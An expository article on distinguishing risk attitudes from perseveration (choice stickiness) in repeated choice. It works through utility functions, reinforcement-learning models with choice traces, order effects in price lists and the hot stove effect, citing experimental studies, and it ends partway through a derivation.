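# Separating risk attitudes from perseveration in repeated choice

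## Risk attitudes, perseveration and the problem of telling them apart

A risk attitude is how an agent trades off expected payoff against the spread of possible payoffs. Perseveration is a tendency to repeat past choices regardless of their outcomes. Psychologists, neuroscientists and economists estimate both from the same sequences of choices, where the two can look alike.

Suppose an agent chooses twenty times between a sure 5 points and a gamble that pays 0 or 10 with equal chance, and it takes the sure 5 in 16 rounds. Both options pay 5 points on average, so the agent may simply dislike risk. Or it may have taken the sure 5 early on, for no particular reason, and then kept repeating that choice. An agent that tossed a fair coin before every round would make 16 or more sure choices only about six times in a thousand. This low probability doesn't rule out repetition, because it was calculated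 by assuming that the agent chooses afresh in every round.

The count of 16 also doesn't show the order of the choices. An agent that gambles in rounds 1 to 4 and then takes the sure 5 sixteen times switches once, while one that gambles in rounds 3, 8, 13 and 19 switches eight times. An agent with no memory and an 80% chance of taking the sure 5 in each round would switch about six times on average, so the record with one switch looks more like repetition, though twenty rounds are too few to be confident.

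### Risk attitude and the certainty equivalent

Risk attitudes are usually described with a utility function, u(x), which gives the value to the agent of receiving x. If u(x) = √x, each further point adds less utility than the one before. The sure 5 then has a utility of √5 ≈ 2.24, while the gamble has an expected utility (the probability-weighted average of its outcomes' utilities) of ½·√0 + ½·√10 ≈ 1.58. A sure 2.5 points would have the same utility as the gamble, so 2.5 is the gamble's certainty equivalent. This is less than the gamble's average outcome of 5, so the agent is risk averse. With u(x) = x, the certainty equivalent is 5 and the agent is risk neutral. With u(x) = x², which bends upward, it is about 7.1 and the agent is risk seeking.

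The risk premium, here 2.5 points, is the average payoff minus the certainty equivalent. In *Risk Aversion in the Small and in the Large*, Pratt (1964) related it to the curvature of u. For a small gamble, the premium is roughly half the variance of the payoff times −u″(x)/u′(x), which measures how sharply the curve bends at x. For √x at 5 points, this measure is 0.1. A gamble between 4 and 6 has a variance of 1, so the premium should be about 0.05, and the exact calculation gives 0.0505. The approximation is only good for small risks. For the gamble between 0 and 10, it gives 1.25, half the true premium.

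Economists usually explain risk aversion by the curvature of the utility function, but this explanation is contested. O'Donoghue and Somerville (2018), in *Modeling Risk Aversion in Economics*, argue that the basic intuition of risk aversion does not depend on the expected-utility model, which has known problems as a description of what people choose. One of these problems affects experiments played for small sums. If a person's utility curve over total wealth bent enough to make them refuse modest gambles at every level of wealth, it would also make them refuse absurdly favourable large ones. An experimenter can still look for the certainty equivalent by varying the sure amount until the agent is indifferent, whatever the reason for the indifference. But perseveration can bias the result, because an agent that sticks with the sure option as the amount falls will seem to value the gamble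 less than it does.

### Stated odds and learned odds

In a decision from description, the agent reads the possible payoffs and their probabilities, whereas in a decision from experience it has to learn them from its own draws. Hertwig and Wulff (2021), in *A Description–Experience Framework of the Psychology of Risk*, describe the three main ways of studying decisions from experience. In the first, people sample both options for free and then make one choice that counts. In the other two, they make repeated choices that all count, and they see either only what the chosen option paid (partial feedback) or also what the other option would have paid (full feedback).

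People choose differently when options are described to them than when they learn about the options from experience. When one option is safe and the other risky, the average gap in choice percentages is 18.7 points with free sampling and 22.7 points with partial feedback. Repetition cannot be the whole cause, because with free sampling people make only one choice that counts per problem, so they have no earlier one to repeat.

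Rare outcomes explain much of this gap, since people tend to choose as if they gave rare events too much weight when they read about them and too little when they experience them. But the gap also appears with even odds. Ludvig and Spetch (2011), in *Of Black Swans and Tossed Coins*, gave the same students a choice between a sure 20 points and a 50/50 chance of 0 or 40. Sometimes the options were described in words and a pie chart, and sometimes they were coloured doors whose payoffs the students learned by opening them. The students were risk averse for described gains and risk seeking for experienced ones, and the pattern reversed for losses. Each door appeared equally often on either side of the screen, so a habit of clicking on one side would not produce this pattern. A measured risk attitude therefore depends on both the person and how they learned the odds.

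Described gambles can also come in long sequences. An agent may know every probability exactly and still repeat its earlier choices. This case is the simplest to analyze, because the payoff in one round gives no information about the payoff in the next.

### Learning, choosing and repeating

The standard experiment for learned odds is the bandit task, in which an agent chooses repeatedly among options whose payoffs it can learn only by choosing them. The task is named after the slot machine, or one-armed bandit. In a worked example from *Ten simple rules for the computational modeling of behavioral data* (Wilson and Collins, 2019), a player makes 1,000 choices between two machines, one of which pays out 20% of the time and the other 80%. The player does not know these rates at the start.

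The simplest model of the learning keeps one number per option, Q, the agent's current estimate of what the option is worth. After each payoff r, the estimate of the chosen option moves:

Q ← Q + α(r − Q)

The term in brackets is the prediction error, the outcome received minus the outcome expected. The learning rate α, between 0 and 1, is the fraction of that error by which the estimate changes. Say the agent puts the gamble at Q = 5 and has α = 0.2. It gambles and gets 0. The prediction error is −5, and the estimate falls to 4. If it gambles again and gets 10, the error is +6 and the estimate rises to 5.2. (Some models use separate learning rates for good and bad surprises, a refinement known as asymmetric learning.)

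To get from estimates to choices, most models use the softmax rule. With two options, the probability of taking the safe one is

P(safe) = 1 / (1 + exp(−β(Q_safe − Q_gamble)))

where β, the inverse temperature, sets how sharply the agent favours the option with the higher value. At β = 0 it chooses at random, and at very large β it nearly always takes the better option. With β = 0.5, a safe option at 5 and a gamble at 4, the probability of the safe choice is 0.62.

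The softmax rule also fixes a problem in the opening example, where a strict maximiser of √x would take the sure 5 in all twenty rounds. If the utilities 2.24 and 1.58 replace the Q values and β is 2.1, the agent takes the sure 5 in 80% of rounds, or 16 of 20 on average.

Stickiness, written φ, is the simplest way to add perseveration. The model gives a bonus to whichever option the agent chose last:

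P(safe) = 1 / (1 + exp(−β(Q_safe − Q_gamble) − φ(C_safe − C_gamble)))

C is 1 for the option chosen in the last round and 0 for the other. If the two options have equal value and φ = 1, the probability of choosing the safe option is 0.73 after a safe choice and 0.27 after a gamble. Payoffs enter only through Q, so the bonus is the same after a win as after a loss. A negative φ describes an agent that tends to alternate.

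Repetition may reach back further than one round. For that, C becomes a choice trace, a running record of how often the agent has recently chosen each option. Sugawara and Katahira (2021), in *Dissociation between asymmetric value updating and perseverance in human reinforcement learning*, update it much as the agent updates Q:

C ← C + τ(1 − C) for the chosen option, and C ← C + τ(0 − C) for the other

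The decay rate τ determines how quickly old choices fade, and τ = 1 gives plain stickiness, in which only the last choice counts. With τ = 0.3 and both traces starting at zero, three safe choices in a row raise the safe trace to 0.30, then 0.51, then 0.66. One gamble then lowers it to 0.46 and raises the gamble's trace to 0.30. The traces still favour the safe option, whereas plain stickiness would now favour the gamble. In both versions of a web experiment, each with 143 people, Sugawara and Katahira found that a model with a gradual trace fitted better than one with plain stickiness.

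### Behaviour that resembles perseveration

A stable preference can easily be mistaken for perseveration. The memoryless agent with an 80% chance of taking the sure 5 makes the same choice in two successive rounds 68% of the time (0.8² + 0.2²), even though its last choice doesn't affect its next. Perseveration shows up as a difference between the rate of safe choices after a safe choice and the rate after a gamble. For the memoryless agent, both rates are 80%.

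Position bias is a preference for an option because of where or in what order it appears. If the sure 5 is always on the left, an agent that presses left 80% of the time makes 16 safe choices in 20, even if it has no preference about risk. Modellers give this bias its own constant, separate from φ. For example, *Sustained MK-801 induced deficit in a novel probabilistic reversal learning task* compares a model that adds a bonus for the last choice with one that adds a fixed bonus for one of two levers. Swapping the sides reveals the bias, because the agent's safe choices drop from 16 to 4.

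Slow learning looks most like perseveration after the payoffs have changed. Suppose an agent values an option at 8, but the option starts paying 2 every time, while a sure 5 is available elsewhere. With α = 0.5, the estimate drops below 5 after two more choices. With α = 0.05, it takes fourteen. Each bad payoff still lowers the slow learner's estimate, and a worse payoff would lower it faster, whereas stickiness does not depend on outcomes.

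An animal can both learn slowly and tend to repeat its last choice. Metha, Brian and colleagues (2020), in *Separating Probability and Reversal Learning in a Novel Probabilistic Reversal Learning Task*, trained mice to choose between two levers that gave a sweet reward 80% and 20% of the time, and then swapped the levers' payoffs. For all ten mice whose data they could fit, the best model included perseveration. The average learning rate after disappointing outcomes was 0.028, at which a lever's estimated value takes about 24 unrewarded choices to fall by half. The average stickiness was 0.74 and the average β was 3.3, so the mice favored the lever they had chosen last as if its reward probability were about 23 percentage points higher. Leaving either the slow learning or the stickiness out of the model would have made its effect look like part of the other.

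Win-stay lose-shift is a rule that repeats a choice that paid and leaves one that did not. Wilson and Collins remark that a choice trace with full updating is very similar to it, but after every loss the trace favours staying and the rule favours leaving. The rule can also imitate risk aversion. In the version that *Asymmetric Reinforcement Learning Explains Human Choice Patterns in Decision-making Under Risk* fits to people's choices, any payoff above zero counts as a win. The sure 5 therefore always counts as a win, while the gamble loses half the time. An agent that follows the rule in 80% of rounds and picks at random in the rest will leave the sure 5 one time in ten and the gamble one time in two. In the long run it takes the sure 5 in 83% of rounds, even though it has no utility curve and no stickiness.

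### Why agents repeat themselves

The oldest answer is habit. In 1911 the psychologist Edward Thorndike proposed, alongside his law of effect (actions that bring reward become more likely), a law of exercise, under which merely performing an action makes it more likely. Legler, Cuevas Rivera and colleagues (2025), in *Cognitive computational model reveals repetition bias in a sequential decision-making task*, tested the idea on 70 people who steered a character through four moves on a grid to hit a target number of points. The target kept changing, so repeating one sequence throughout was a poor strategy. The model that best explained the choices combined reward seeking with a tendency to repeat sequences the person had used often. The design encouraged repetition, since the screen marked a default sequence and half of the blocks offered an occasional bonus for using it. *Characterizing Human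 Habits in the Lab* also reports that people tend to repeat choices they have made often, though this effect is smaller than that of reward.

It is less clear whether perseveration is a habit. A common test for habit is to make a reward worthless after long training and see whether people keep working for it. *Shifting the Balance Between Goals and Habits* describes five experiments in which repetition failed to produce this behaviour in people. Past choices can influence later ones without making people indifferent to outcomes.

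Repeating a choice also saves the effort of deciding again. Under time pressure, people often repeat an earlier action even when they meant to do something else. In the opening example, a risk-neutral agent loses nothing by repeating, because both options have the same average payoff.

Gershman (2020), in *Origin of perseveration in the trade-off between reward and complexity*, derives perseveration from a limit on memory. A policy is a rule that assigns actions to situations, and its complexity is the amount of information, in bits, that the situation carries about the action. A policy of doing the same thing everywhere has a complexity of zero. For an agent that wants as much reward as possible from a limited number of bits, the best policy chooses action a in situation s with a probability proportional to

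exp(β·Q(s, a) + log P(a))

where P(a) is how often the agent takes that action across all situations. The last term is a form of perseveration. If an agent takes the safe option in 80% of rounds overall, and then meets a round in which the two options are worth the same to it, the formula has it take the safe option with a probability of exactly 80%.

Gershman checked the formula against data from 91 people learning which response to give to each picture and 1,000 players of an online task-switching game. The theory requires the weight on log P(a) to be 1. When he estimated the weight separately for each person, 89% of the estimates in the learning data and 96% in the game data fell between 0.5 and 1.5. The fit was worst for people with the simplest policies, who earned less than the maximum the theory allows for policies that simple. The account also applies only when situations differ.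 If every round offers the same sure 5 and the same gamble, there is nothing to compress, so repetition must have another cause or carry over from more varied tasks.

### What each cause predicts

The agent's reason for taking the sure 5 matters once something changes, though it would hardly matter if all twenty rounds were alike and no others followed. To see why, we can compare a risk-averse agent with u(x) = √x, β = 2.1 and no stickiness to a risk-neutral, perseverating agent with β = 0.5 and φ = 2. Both know the odds. The table shows the results of applying the formulas above to each agent.

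| Change | Risk-averse agent | Perseverating agent |
|---|---|---|
| None | Takes the sure 5 in 80% of rounds | Repeats its last choice in 88% of rounds |
| Same payoffs on two new buttons | Takes the sure 5 with 80% probability from the first round | Chooses at random in the first round, then repeats as before |
| Experimenter forces a gamble | Takes the sure 5 next with 80% probability | Takes the sure 5 next with 12% probability |
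| All payoffs ten times larger | Takes the sure amount in 99% of rounds | Repeats in 88% of rounds, as before |
| Sure amount cut from 5 to 2 | Takes it in 41% of rounds | Takes it with 62% probability after a sure choice, 3% after a gamble |

Someone who mistakes a perseverating agent for a risk-averse one will wrongly expect it to turn down new gambles and to grow more cautious as the stakes rise. The opposite mistake is just as serious, since forcing a risk-averse agent to gamble once or twice would not end its caution.

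These predictions depend on what the perseverating agent repeats. In the table, it repeats a particular button, but an agent could instead repeat a side of the screen or a whole sequence of moves, as Legler's participants did. It could even repeat the act of taking whatever is certain. Introducing two new buttons would not disrupt that habit, and the agent's first choice between them would look just like risk aversion. A forced gamble would still distinguish it from a risk-averse agent.

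## How repetition distorts counts of safe and risky choices

The simplest way to measure a risk attitude is to offer the same choice many times and count the safe answers. This works if the agent decides afresh each time. Loomes and Pogrebna (2017) make this assumption explicit in *Do Preference Reversals Disappear When We Allow for Probabilistic Choice?* In their model, a person choosing between a lottery and a series of sure amounts doesn't remember the earlier choices. If the agent perseverates, the count can mislead, even when the agent knows all the odds and has nothing to learn.

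To see how much repetition distorts the counts, let u be β times the value of the safe option minus the value of the gamble, so that u = β(V_safe − V_gamble). It is zero for an indifferent agent and positive for one that prefers the safe option. Under the softmax rule without stickiness, u is the log-odds of a safe choice, which is the logarithm of the ratio of the probability of a safe choice to that of a gamble. With stickiness φ, the log-odds are u + φ after a safe choice and u − φ after a gamble.

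### False differences between identical agents

Suppose an indifferent agent has φ = 2.94, so that it repeats its last choice with probability 0.95. It makes its first choice by tossing a coin. Over many sessions of 100 rounds, it averages 50 safe choices per session. But it switches only about five times per session, so the count in any one session depends heavily on the lengths of a few long runs.

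Two choices that are k rounds apart have a correlation of (2 × 0.95 − 1)^k = 0.9^k. The variance of the number of safe choices in n rounds is therefore

n/4 + ½ Σ (n − k) 0.9^k, with k running from 1 to n − 1

For 100 rounds, the variance is 25 + 405 = 430, so the standard deviation is about 20.7. An agent that tossed a coin every round would have a variance of only 25 and a standard deviation of 5.

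A binomial test compares the count with what independent coin tosses would produce. At the 5% level, an agent is classified as non-neutral if it makes fewer than 40 or more than 60 safe choices in 100. By the normal approximation, the repeating agent's count falls outside the 40–60 range roughly 60% of the time. A researcher who tested 100 copies of this agent would report about 30 risk-averse agents, 30 risk-seeking ones and 40 neutral ones, though all 100 are indifferent.

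This agent makes at least 16 safe choices in 20 rounds 31% of the time. The 16 safe choices in the opening example would therefore not be unusual for it, though they would be very unlikely for a coin-tosser.

Longer sessions don't solve the problem. Over 1,000 rounds, the repeater's share of safe choices settles closer to 50%, but the test becomes stricter at the same pace and is wrong about 65% of the time. In a long session, stickiness multiplies the variance of that share by e^φ, which is 19 here. With weaker stickiness (φ = 1), the test is wrong less often, about one time in five over 100 rounds.

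The group average is more reliable than the individual scores, because agents who appear risk-averse only because they repeat safe choices cancel out those who appear risk-seeking only because they repeat risky ones. This holds only if agents are equally likely to start with the safe or the risky option.

### The weight of the first choice

Agents often have a reason to start with the safe option. It may be the default on the screen, or the one they used in a practice round, or the one listed first, a position that some language models favour. If the indifferent repeater always starts with the safe option, its probability of choosing safe in round t is

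½ + ½ × 0.9^(t − 1)

The agent's probability of choosing the safe option is 100% in the first round, 95% in the second and 74% in the eighth. It averages 72% over 20 rounds, or 14.4 safe choices. The agent never gambles in 38% of sessions, and it takes the safe option at least 16 times in 53%.

This bias fades in longer sessions. Over 100 rounds, the average share of safe choices is 55%. But if an experimenter splits the 100 rounds into five blocks of 20 and restarts the agent on the safe option in each block, the average is 72% again. Unlike the false differences above, this bias remains after averaging over any number of agents, because they all start on the safe option.

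### Exaggeration of a real preference

If the agent prefers the safe option, repetition can make the preference look stronger than it is. For example, if β = 0.5, the safe option pays 5 points, and the agent's certainty equivalent for the gamble is 4 points, then u = 0.5 and the agent would choose safe 62% of the time without stickiness.

With stickiness, the choices come in runs. A run ends with the probability of switching, so its average length is one divided by that probability. For safe choices this is 1 + e^(u + φ), and for gambles it is 1 + e^(φ − u). The long-run odds of a safe choice are the ratio of the two:

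(1 + e^(u + φ)) / (1 + e^(φ − u))

At φ = 0, the ratio is e^u, as expected without perseveration. When φ is very large, the 1s in the formula become negligible and the ratio approaches e^(2u), so the log-odds rise from u towards 2u. The exponent doubles because the pull towards the safe option lengthens the safe runs and shortens the gambling runs.

The table gives the results for u = 0.5. The last column shows the pull that someone would infer from the share of safe choices if they ignored repetition.

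| φ | Average safe run (rounds) | Average gambling run (rounds) | Safe share | Inferred pull |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| −2 | 1.2 | 1.1 | 53% | 0.12 |
| −1 | 1.6 | 1.2 | 57% | 0.27 |
| 0 | 2.6 | 1.6 | 62% | 0.50 |
| 1 | 5.5 | 2.6 | 67% | 0.73 |
| 2 | 13.2 | 5.5 | 71% | 0.88 |
| Very large | Very long | Very long | 73% | 1.00 |

At φ = 2, someone who knew β but ignored stickiness would estimate the certainty equivalent at about 3.2 points instead of 4. The error is limited because the inferred pull toward the safe option can't exceed twice the true one. In the long run, repetition alone will therefore not turn a slight preference for safety into 95% safe choices, but it can in a short session if the agent happens to choose the safe option first.

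### When repetition hides a risk attitude

The long-run formula applies once the agent's first choice no longer affects its behavior. Suppose the agent with u = 0.5 has φ = 3 and starts with a gamble. In the long run it would choose safe 72% of the time, but over the first 20 rounds it averages only 42%. It looks mildly risk seeking because it takes so long to switch from the gamble to the safe option.

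Repetition also makes preferences look weaker when the questions vary. Suppose half the questions in a shuffled set have a pull of +1 towards the safe option and half have a pull of −1, and an agent with φ = 2 tends to repeat its previous type of choice, safe or risky. Whatever the current question, the previous choice is equally likely to have been safe or risky. Where the pull is +1, the agent chooses safe 95% of the time after a safe choice and 27% of the time after a gamble. The average is 61%, compared with 73% without stickiness. The pull inferred from 61% is 0.45, less than half the true value. Stickiness would exaggerate the preference if a single question were repeated, but it weakens the apparent preference here because the earlier choices were responses to other questions.

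The surrounding questions matter even more if they all favor the same option. If the agent meets a question with a pull of +1 toward the safe option after a long series of excellent gambles, it has almost certainly just gambled, and it takes the safe option only 27% of the time. Its answer will usually look like a preference for the gamble, even though it prefers the safe option in this question.

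When a single question is repeated, a tendency to alternate always hides a preference between the options, as the negative values of φ in the table show. An agent with a strong tendency to alternate will split its choices almost evenly, whatever its risk attitude.

### Order effects in price lists

In a price list, an agent chooses between one gamble and each of a series of sure amounts. The experimenter takes the amount at which the agent switches as the gamble's certainty equivalent. The sure amounts usually rise or fall step by step, so each question resembles the one before it, and stickiness shifts the switch point in a predictable direction.

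A risk-neutral agent with β = 1 and φ = 1.5 chooses between a gamble worth 5 points and a sure amount x. Its log-odds of taking the sure amount are (x − 5) + 1.5 after a sure choice and (x − 5) − 1.5 after a gamble. In a rising list, the agent starts by gambling because the first sure amounts are tiny. It then tends to repeat that choice, so the sure amount becomes more likely only when x passes 6.5. In a falling list, it starts by taking the sure amount, and the gamble becomes more likely only when x drops below 3.5. An experimenter would therefore judge the agent risk seeking from the rising list alone and risk averse from the falling list alone.

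More generally, the tipping points are 5 + φ/β and 5 − φ/β. Their midpoint is the true value of 5, and the gap between them is 2φ/β, here 3 points. Some designs run the list in both directions for this reason. The midpoint is only correct if the agent's tendency to repeat is equally strong for safe and risky choices.

A tipping point is where the agent is as likely to switch as to stay. An agent whose choices are partly random will often switch before reaching it, because every row gives it another chance to switch. If the rows in the example run from 0 to 10 in steps of 1, the switch point calculated from the average number of sure choices is about 5.85 in the rising list and 4.15 in the falling one. The midpoint is still 5, but the gap is only 1.7. The gap approaches 3 as the choices become less random, with φ/β held at 1.5. Setting the gap equal to 2φ/β will therefore underestimate a noisy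 agent's stickiness.

It also matters how the experimenter defines the switch. An agent with β = 1 and no stickiness will sometimes take a low sure amount by chance and then go back to gambling. If the experimenter records only the first switch, it will come at about 4.2 on average in the rising list and 5.8 in the falling one. This gap is in the opposite direction to the one stickiness produces, so the two can partly cancel. Counting all the sure choices avoids this problem.

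### How people answer price lists

Stickiness matters most where the agent has no strong preference. In the example, this is between 3.5 and 6.5, where the last choice determines which option is more likely. For people, this range may be wide. In *Imprecision as an Account of Violations of Independence and Betweenness*, Butler and Loomes asked people to compare a fixed lottery with a series of alternatives and say whether they "definitely" or "probably" preferred their choice. For half the participants, the alternatives started clearly better than the fixed lottery and got steadily worse, and for the other half they started clearly worse and improved. The "probably" answers mark what Butler and Loomes call an imprecision interval, a range in which a person has to choose without being sure which option they prefer.

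In *Ranges of Randomization*, Agranov and Ortoleva (2023) measured this uncertainty differently, by letting people mix the two options in each row of a list instead of picking one. Most people chose to mix in most of the questions, and over very wide ranges of values. An earlier answer could therefore influence a later one in many questions.

The best direct evidence on order does not show the effect that stickiness predicts. In *Risk aversion and framing effects*, Lévy-Garboua, Maafi and colleagues (2011) gave 240 people in France several versions of a standard list devised by Charles Holt and Susan Laury. The list has ten choices between a safer lottery (€2 or €1.60) and a riskier one (€3.85 or €0.10), and the chance of each lottery's larger prize changes from row to row. The safer lottery is much better when that chance is 10%, but at 100% the riskier one is certain to pay more. A risk-neutral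 person would pick the safer lottery four times.

If people tended to repeat their previous choice, they would make more safe choices when the list started at 10% than when it started at 100%. Lévy-Garboua and colleagues found a small difference in the other direction. When the questions came one at a time, people averaged 6.1 safe choices if the list started at 10% and 6.5 if it started at 100%. With prizes ten times larger, the averages were 7.1 and 7.3. When all ten low-stakes questions appeared together, both averages were 5.9.

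These figures leave out people who switched back and forth or who preferred €2 to a certain €3.85. Lévy-Garboua and colleagues suggest that starting at 100% gives people an obvious first answer, which helps them answer the rest consistently. When the list starts at 10%, a person unsure of their preferences may try the riskier lottery too early and then return to the safer one, which lowers the count of safe choices. In support of this, 25% of the low-stakes lists that started at 10% had inconsistent answers, compared with 14% of those that started at 100%. But the difference in safe choices also appears, though less reliably, among consistent answers, where such early mistakes can't be the cause.

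The result doesn't rule out stickiness, since a stronger effect in the other direction could hide it. Each person also answered three or four lists in a row, so habits from one list could carry over to the next. Still, the result means experimenters can't assume that people will stay too long with whatever they chose first.

Reversing the order also won't remove every distortion that a list creates. In *Preference Reversals During Risk Elicitation*, Kusev, van Schaik and colleagues presented the sure amounts in random order and changed only their spacing. For a 1% chance of winning £400, which is worth £4 on average, one set of amounts was £1, £2.70, £7.30, £20, £54.20, £147.30 and £400. The other rose in equal steps from £0.40 to £7.60, with £4 in the middle. People came out as risk averse in 31% of cases with unequal spacing when the chance of winning was 25% or less, and in 87% of cases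 with equal spacing across all the gambles for gains.

Kusev and colleagues conclude that people construct their preferences during the task, but some of the reversal may come from how the certainty equivalent was calculated. Kusev and colleagues estimated it as the midpoint between the lowest sure amount a person accepted and the highest one they rejected. Someone who valued the 1% gamble at exactly £4 would reject £2.70 and accept £7.30, so the midpoint would be £5 and this risk-neutral person would be classified as risk seeking. Stickiness is a poor explanation for the result, because most of the unequally spaced amounts are far above £4. A person who got into the habit of accepting them would also accept some low ones, and would therefore look more risk averse.

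Other features of lists also affect measured risk attitudes. Habib, Friedman and colleagues (2017), in *Payoff and presentation modulation of elicited risk preferences in MPLs*, found that some changes in spacing raise measured risk aversion and some graphical displays lower it. Freeman, Halevy and Kneeland, in *Eliciting Risk Preferences Using Choice Lists*, found that people choose a risky lottery over a sure payment more often when the choice is part of a list than when it stands alone. A single choice has no earlier row to repeat, but it also differs from a list in other ways. Freeman and colleagues attribute their result to how people treat the random selection of one row for payment.

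### How people answer the same question again

People often give different answers to the same question about risk. Loomes and Pogrebna describe a 1951 experiment in which Frederick Mosteller and Philip Nogee offered people a gamble with a one-third chance of losing 5 cents and a two-thirds chance of winning a prize that varied in size. Each prize came up to 14 times over several weeks. One participant always refused when the prize was 5 or 7 cents and always accepted at 16 cents. For prizes in between, he accepted between 7% and 93% of the time, and more often as the prize grew. Spreading the repetitions over weeks makes it less likely that each answer is just a repeat of the last.

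If stickiness were strong, answers should vary much less when repetitions come one after another than when other questions separate them. Agranov and Ortoleva (2015), in *Stochastic Choice and Preferences for Randomization*, tested both arrangements on 80 students. In one part, the students saw each pair of lotteries three times, separated by other questions, without being told about the repetition. In a later part, they saw the same question three times in a row and knew in advance that it would repeat. The lotteries had stated odds, and the students got no feedback. The experimenters paid for only one randomly selected round from these two parts, so that students could not build a portfolio by spreading their choices over both lotteries.

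When the repetitions were separated, 90% of the students changed their answer to at least one question, compared with 71% when the repetitions were consecutive. Nearly all the changes came in four "hard" questions where neither lottery was clearly better. On each of these, 39% to 51% of students changed their answer with separated repetitions, and 33% to 48% with consecutive ones. Putting the repetitions together therefore reduced the variation only slightly.

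These percentages don't prove that people were alternating, because the memoryless agent with an 80% chance of taking the safe option would also give mixed answers to three identical questions 48% of the time (1 − 0.8³ − 0.2³). The students' explanations and response times are better evidence. Of the 52 students who changed an answer in the consecutive repetitions and whose explanations the coders classified alike, 41 said they had done so on purpose, usually to hedge or diversify. They gave these reasons after the experiment and had no financial incentive to be accurate, but the response times are consistent with what they said. Students took a median of 7 seconds to answer a hard question the first time and 2 seconds for each immediate repetition. This is about as long as they took to repeat an obvious answer, so they were probably not weighing the lotteries again.

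In one of the separated rounds for each question, students could pay one token (5 cents) to have the computer toss a coin between the lotteries, and 29% did so at least once. Switching persisted at higher stakes. When Agranov and Ortoleva asked 26 Caltech students one of the hard questions three times in a row, with prizes of up to $45, half changed their answer.

Hedging like this makes a person's choices dependent, as perseveration does, but the dependence has the opposite sign. In the simple model, it looks like a negative φ, which pushes the count towards an even split and hides the person's risk attitude. Agranov and Ortoleva argue that this hedging is not mere indifference, because indifferent people should switch only when the lotteries are almost equally valuable to them, and differences in expected utility did not explain the pattern of switching. The habit also seems to extend beyond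 gambles. Agranov and Ortoleva (2022) report in their survey, *Revealed Preferences for Randomization*, that people who like to randomize in one kind of decision tend to do so in others.

Hedging makes sense when people know that a question will be repeated and only one answer will count. In other settings, people tend to repeat their choices. *Opposite effects of choice history and evidence history resolve a paradox* cites findings of more repetition than chance would produce in perceptual judgments, free choices and economic decisions. Most of this evidence comes from perception, where a participant might judge which of two moving patterns of dots is more coherent. These tasks do not measure attitudes to risk, but their results show that repetition need not come from learning. *Choice history biases subsequent evidence accumulation* reports six experiments. In the two that gave no feedback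 after each choice, the previous choice still biased the next one. In the other four, it did so after both errors and correct answers.

The average can also hide large differences between people. In the dot task of *Persistent activity in human parietal cortex mediates perceptual choice repetition bias*, 34 of the 60 participants repeated their choices more than half the time and 25 alternated more than half the time. Their repetition rates correlated at 0.51 across two sessions, so the tendency was fairly stable. If people differ as much when they choose between gambles, counts of safe choices will rank them wrongly. Of two people with the same pull of 0.5 towards safety, one with φ = 1 would choose the safe option 67% of the time and one with φ = −1 would choose it 57% of the time. This difference would reappear whenever they took the test again and would look like a stable difference in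 risk aversion.

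## How learning from experience produces caution without risk aversion

An agent that has to learn the odds from experience may come to avoid a gamble even if it cares only about average payoffs and has no tendency to repeat its choices. It may stop gambling after a bad result and never find out that the gamble was worth taking, or it may learn more from bad surprises than from good ones. Neither happens to an agent that already knows the odds, because it has nothing to learn from a bad outcome.

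### The hot stove effect

The hot stove effect is a bias against risky options that arises when bad early outcomes stop an agent from trying them again. The name comes from Mark Twain's remark that after jumping on a hot stove, a cat will never jump on any stove again, even a cold one.

Suppose an agent with α = 0.2 always takes the option with the higher estimate, and initially values both the sure 5 and the gamble between 0 and 10 at 5 points. If the gamble pays 0, the agent's estimate of it falls to 4, and the agent takes the sure 5 in every later round. It then learns nothing more about the gamble, so the estimate stays at 4. If the gamble had paid 10 instead, the estimate would have risen to 6. That is also off by 1, but the agent would have kept gambling and had a chance to correct it. If the next gamble then paid 0, the estimate would fall to 4.8 and the agent would stop gambling for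 good.

Denrell and March (2001), in *Adaptation as Information Restriction*, offered this mechanism as an alternative explanation for caution and resistance to change, which others usually attribute to the traits of people, organizations or cultures. March had already simulated such learners in 1996 and found that they could become either risk averse or risk seeking. Denrell (2007), in *Adaptive Learning and Risk Taking*, developed a formal theory and showed that a risk-neutral agent may learn to prefer a sure thing to a gamble with the same average payoff and a symmetric distribution, even if the agent learns optimally. Testing an option that looks poor means giving up expected payoff in the short run, so even a good policy sometimes abandons an option too early.

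Denrell also found that risk seeking can emerge when the gamble usually pays a little more than its average and occasionally pays far less. For example, a gamble with a 90% chance of 6 and a 10% chance of −4 also averages 5 points. After five draws, 59% of agents will have seen only 6s, so the gamble will look better to them than a sure 5.

An agent's estimate of an option can be biased even if the agent doesn't abandon the option completely. Denrell (2024), in *Adaptive Sampling Policies Imply Biased Beliefs*, considers an agent that draws twice from an option whose payoffs are normally distributed with a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. The agent then draws ten more times if the first two payoffs average more than 0, and only once more otherwise. Its final average is −0.14 in expectation and is negative 59% of the time, because the later draws dilute a good start more than a bad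 one. An initial average of 1 shrinks to 1/6 in expectation after ten more draws, but an initial average of −1 shrinks only to −2/3 after one more.

Denrell proves that the final average is too low for any payoff distribution if better first payoffs lead the agent to draw more often. The same is true of agents that give more weight to recent payoffs. Agents that update by Bayes' rule are correct on average across all the options they might face. But if payoffs and prior beliefs are normally distributed, more than half of these agents still estimate a value below the prior mean. The bias in simple averages disappears as the number of draws grows.

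Even when the estimates become accurate, the agent's choices may remain cautious. *Algorithmic Risk Aversion and Recommendation-Mediated Demand* (Haupt and Narayanan, 2026) studies ε-greedy, a standard algorithm that takes the option with the best average payoff so far, except in a small fraction ε of rounds, when it picks at random. In the paper, ε falls towards zero slowly enough that the algorithm never stops exploring. One option always pays 0, while the other has random payoffs that are symmetric around 0. When the total payoff from the random option is above zero, the algorithm chooses that option in nearly every round, so the total moves quickly and soon drops below zero. When the total is below zero, the algorithm rarely chooses the random option, so the total can stay negative for a very long time. Haupt and Narayanan prove that the probability of choosing the sure option approaches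 1.

They also describe two ways to remove the bias. One adds a bonus to options that the algorithm has rarely tried. The other divides each payoff by the square root of the algorithm's probability of choosing that option, which gives more weight to payoffs from options it is less likely to choose. Fully correcting the payoff estimates, so that they are unbiased, makes the algorithm risk seeking in their simulations.

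### A learner that believes the last outcome it saw

We can calculate the combined effect of sampling and stickiness exactly for an agent with α = 1. This agent sees only the payoff of the option it chooses. It values the gamble at whatever it paid the last time the agent chose it, 0 or 10, and always values the sure option at 5.

Let u = 5β. Without stickiness, the log-odds of a safe choice are u if the last gamble paid 0 and −u if it paid 10. As before, stickiness adds φ after a safe choice and subtracts φ after a gamble.

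To find the long-run share of safe choices, we can count how many the agent makes between one gamble and the next. After a gamble that pays 0, it switches to the safe option with probability 1/(1 + e^(φ − u)). Once there, it stays for an average of 1 + e^(u + φ) rounds. The expected number of safe choices before the next gamble is the product of the two:

x = (1 + e^(u + φ)) / (1 + e^(φ − u))

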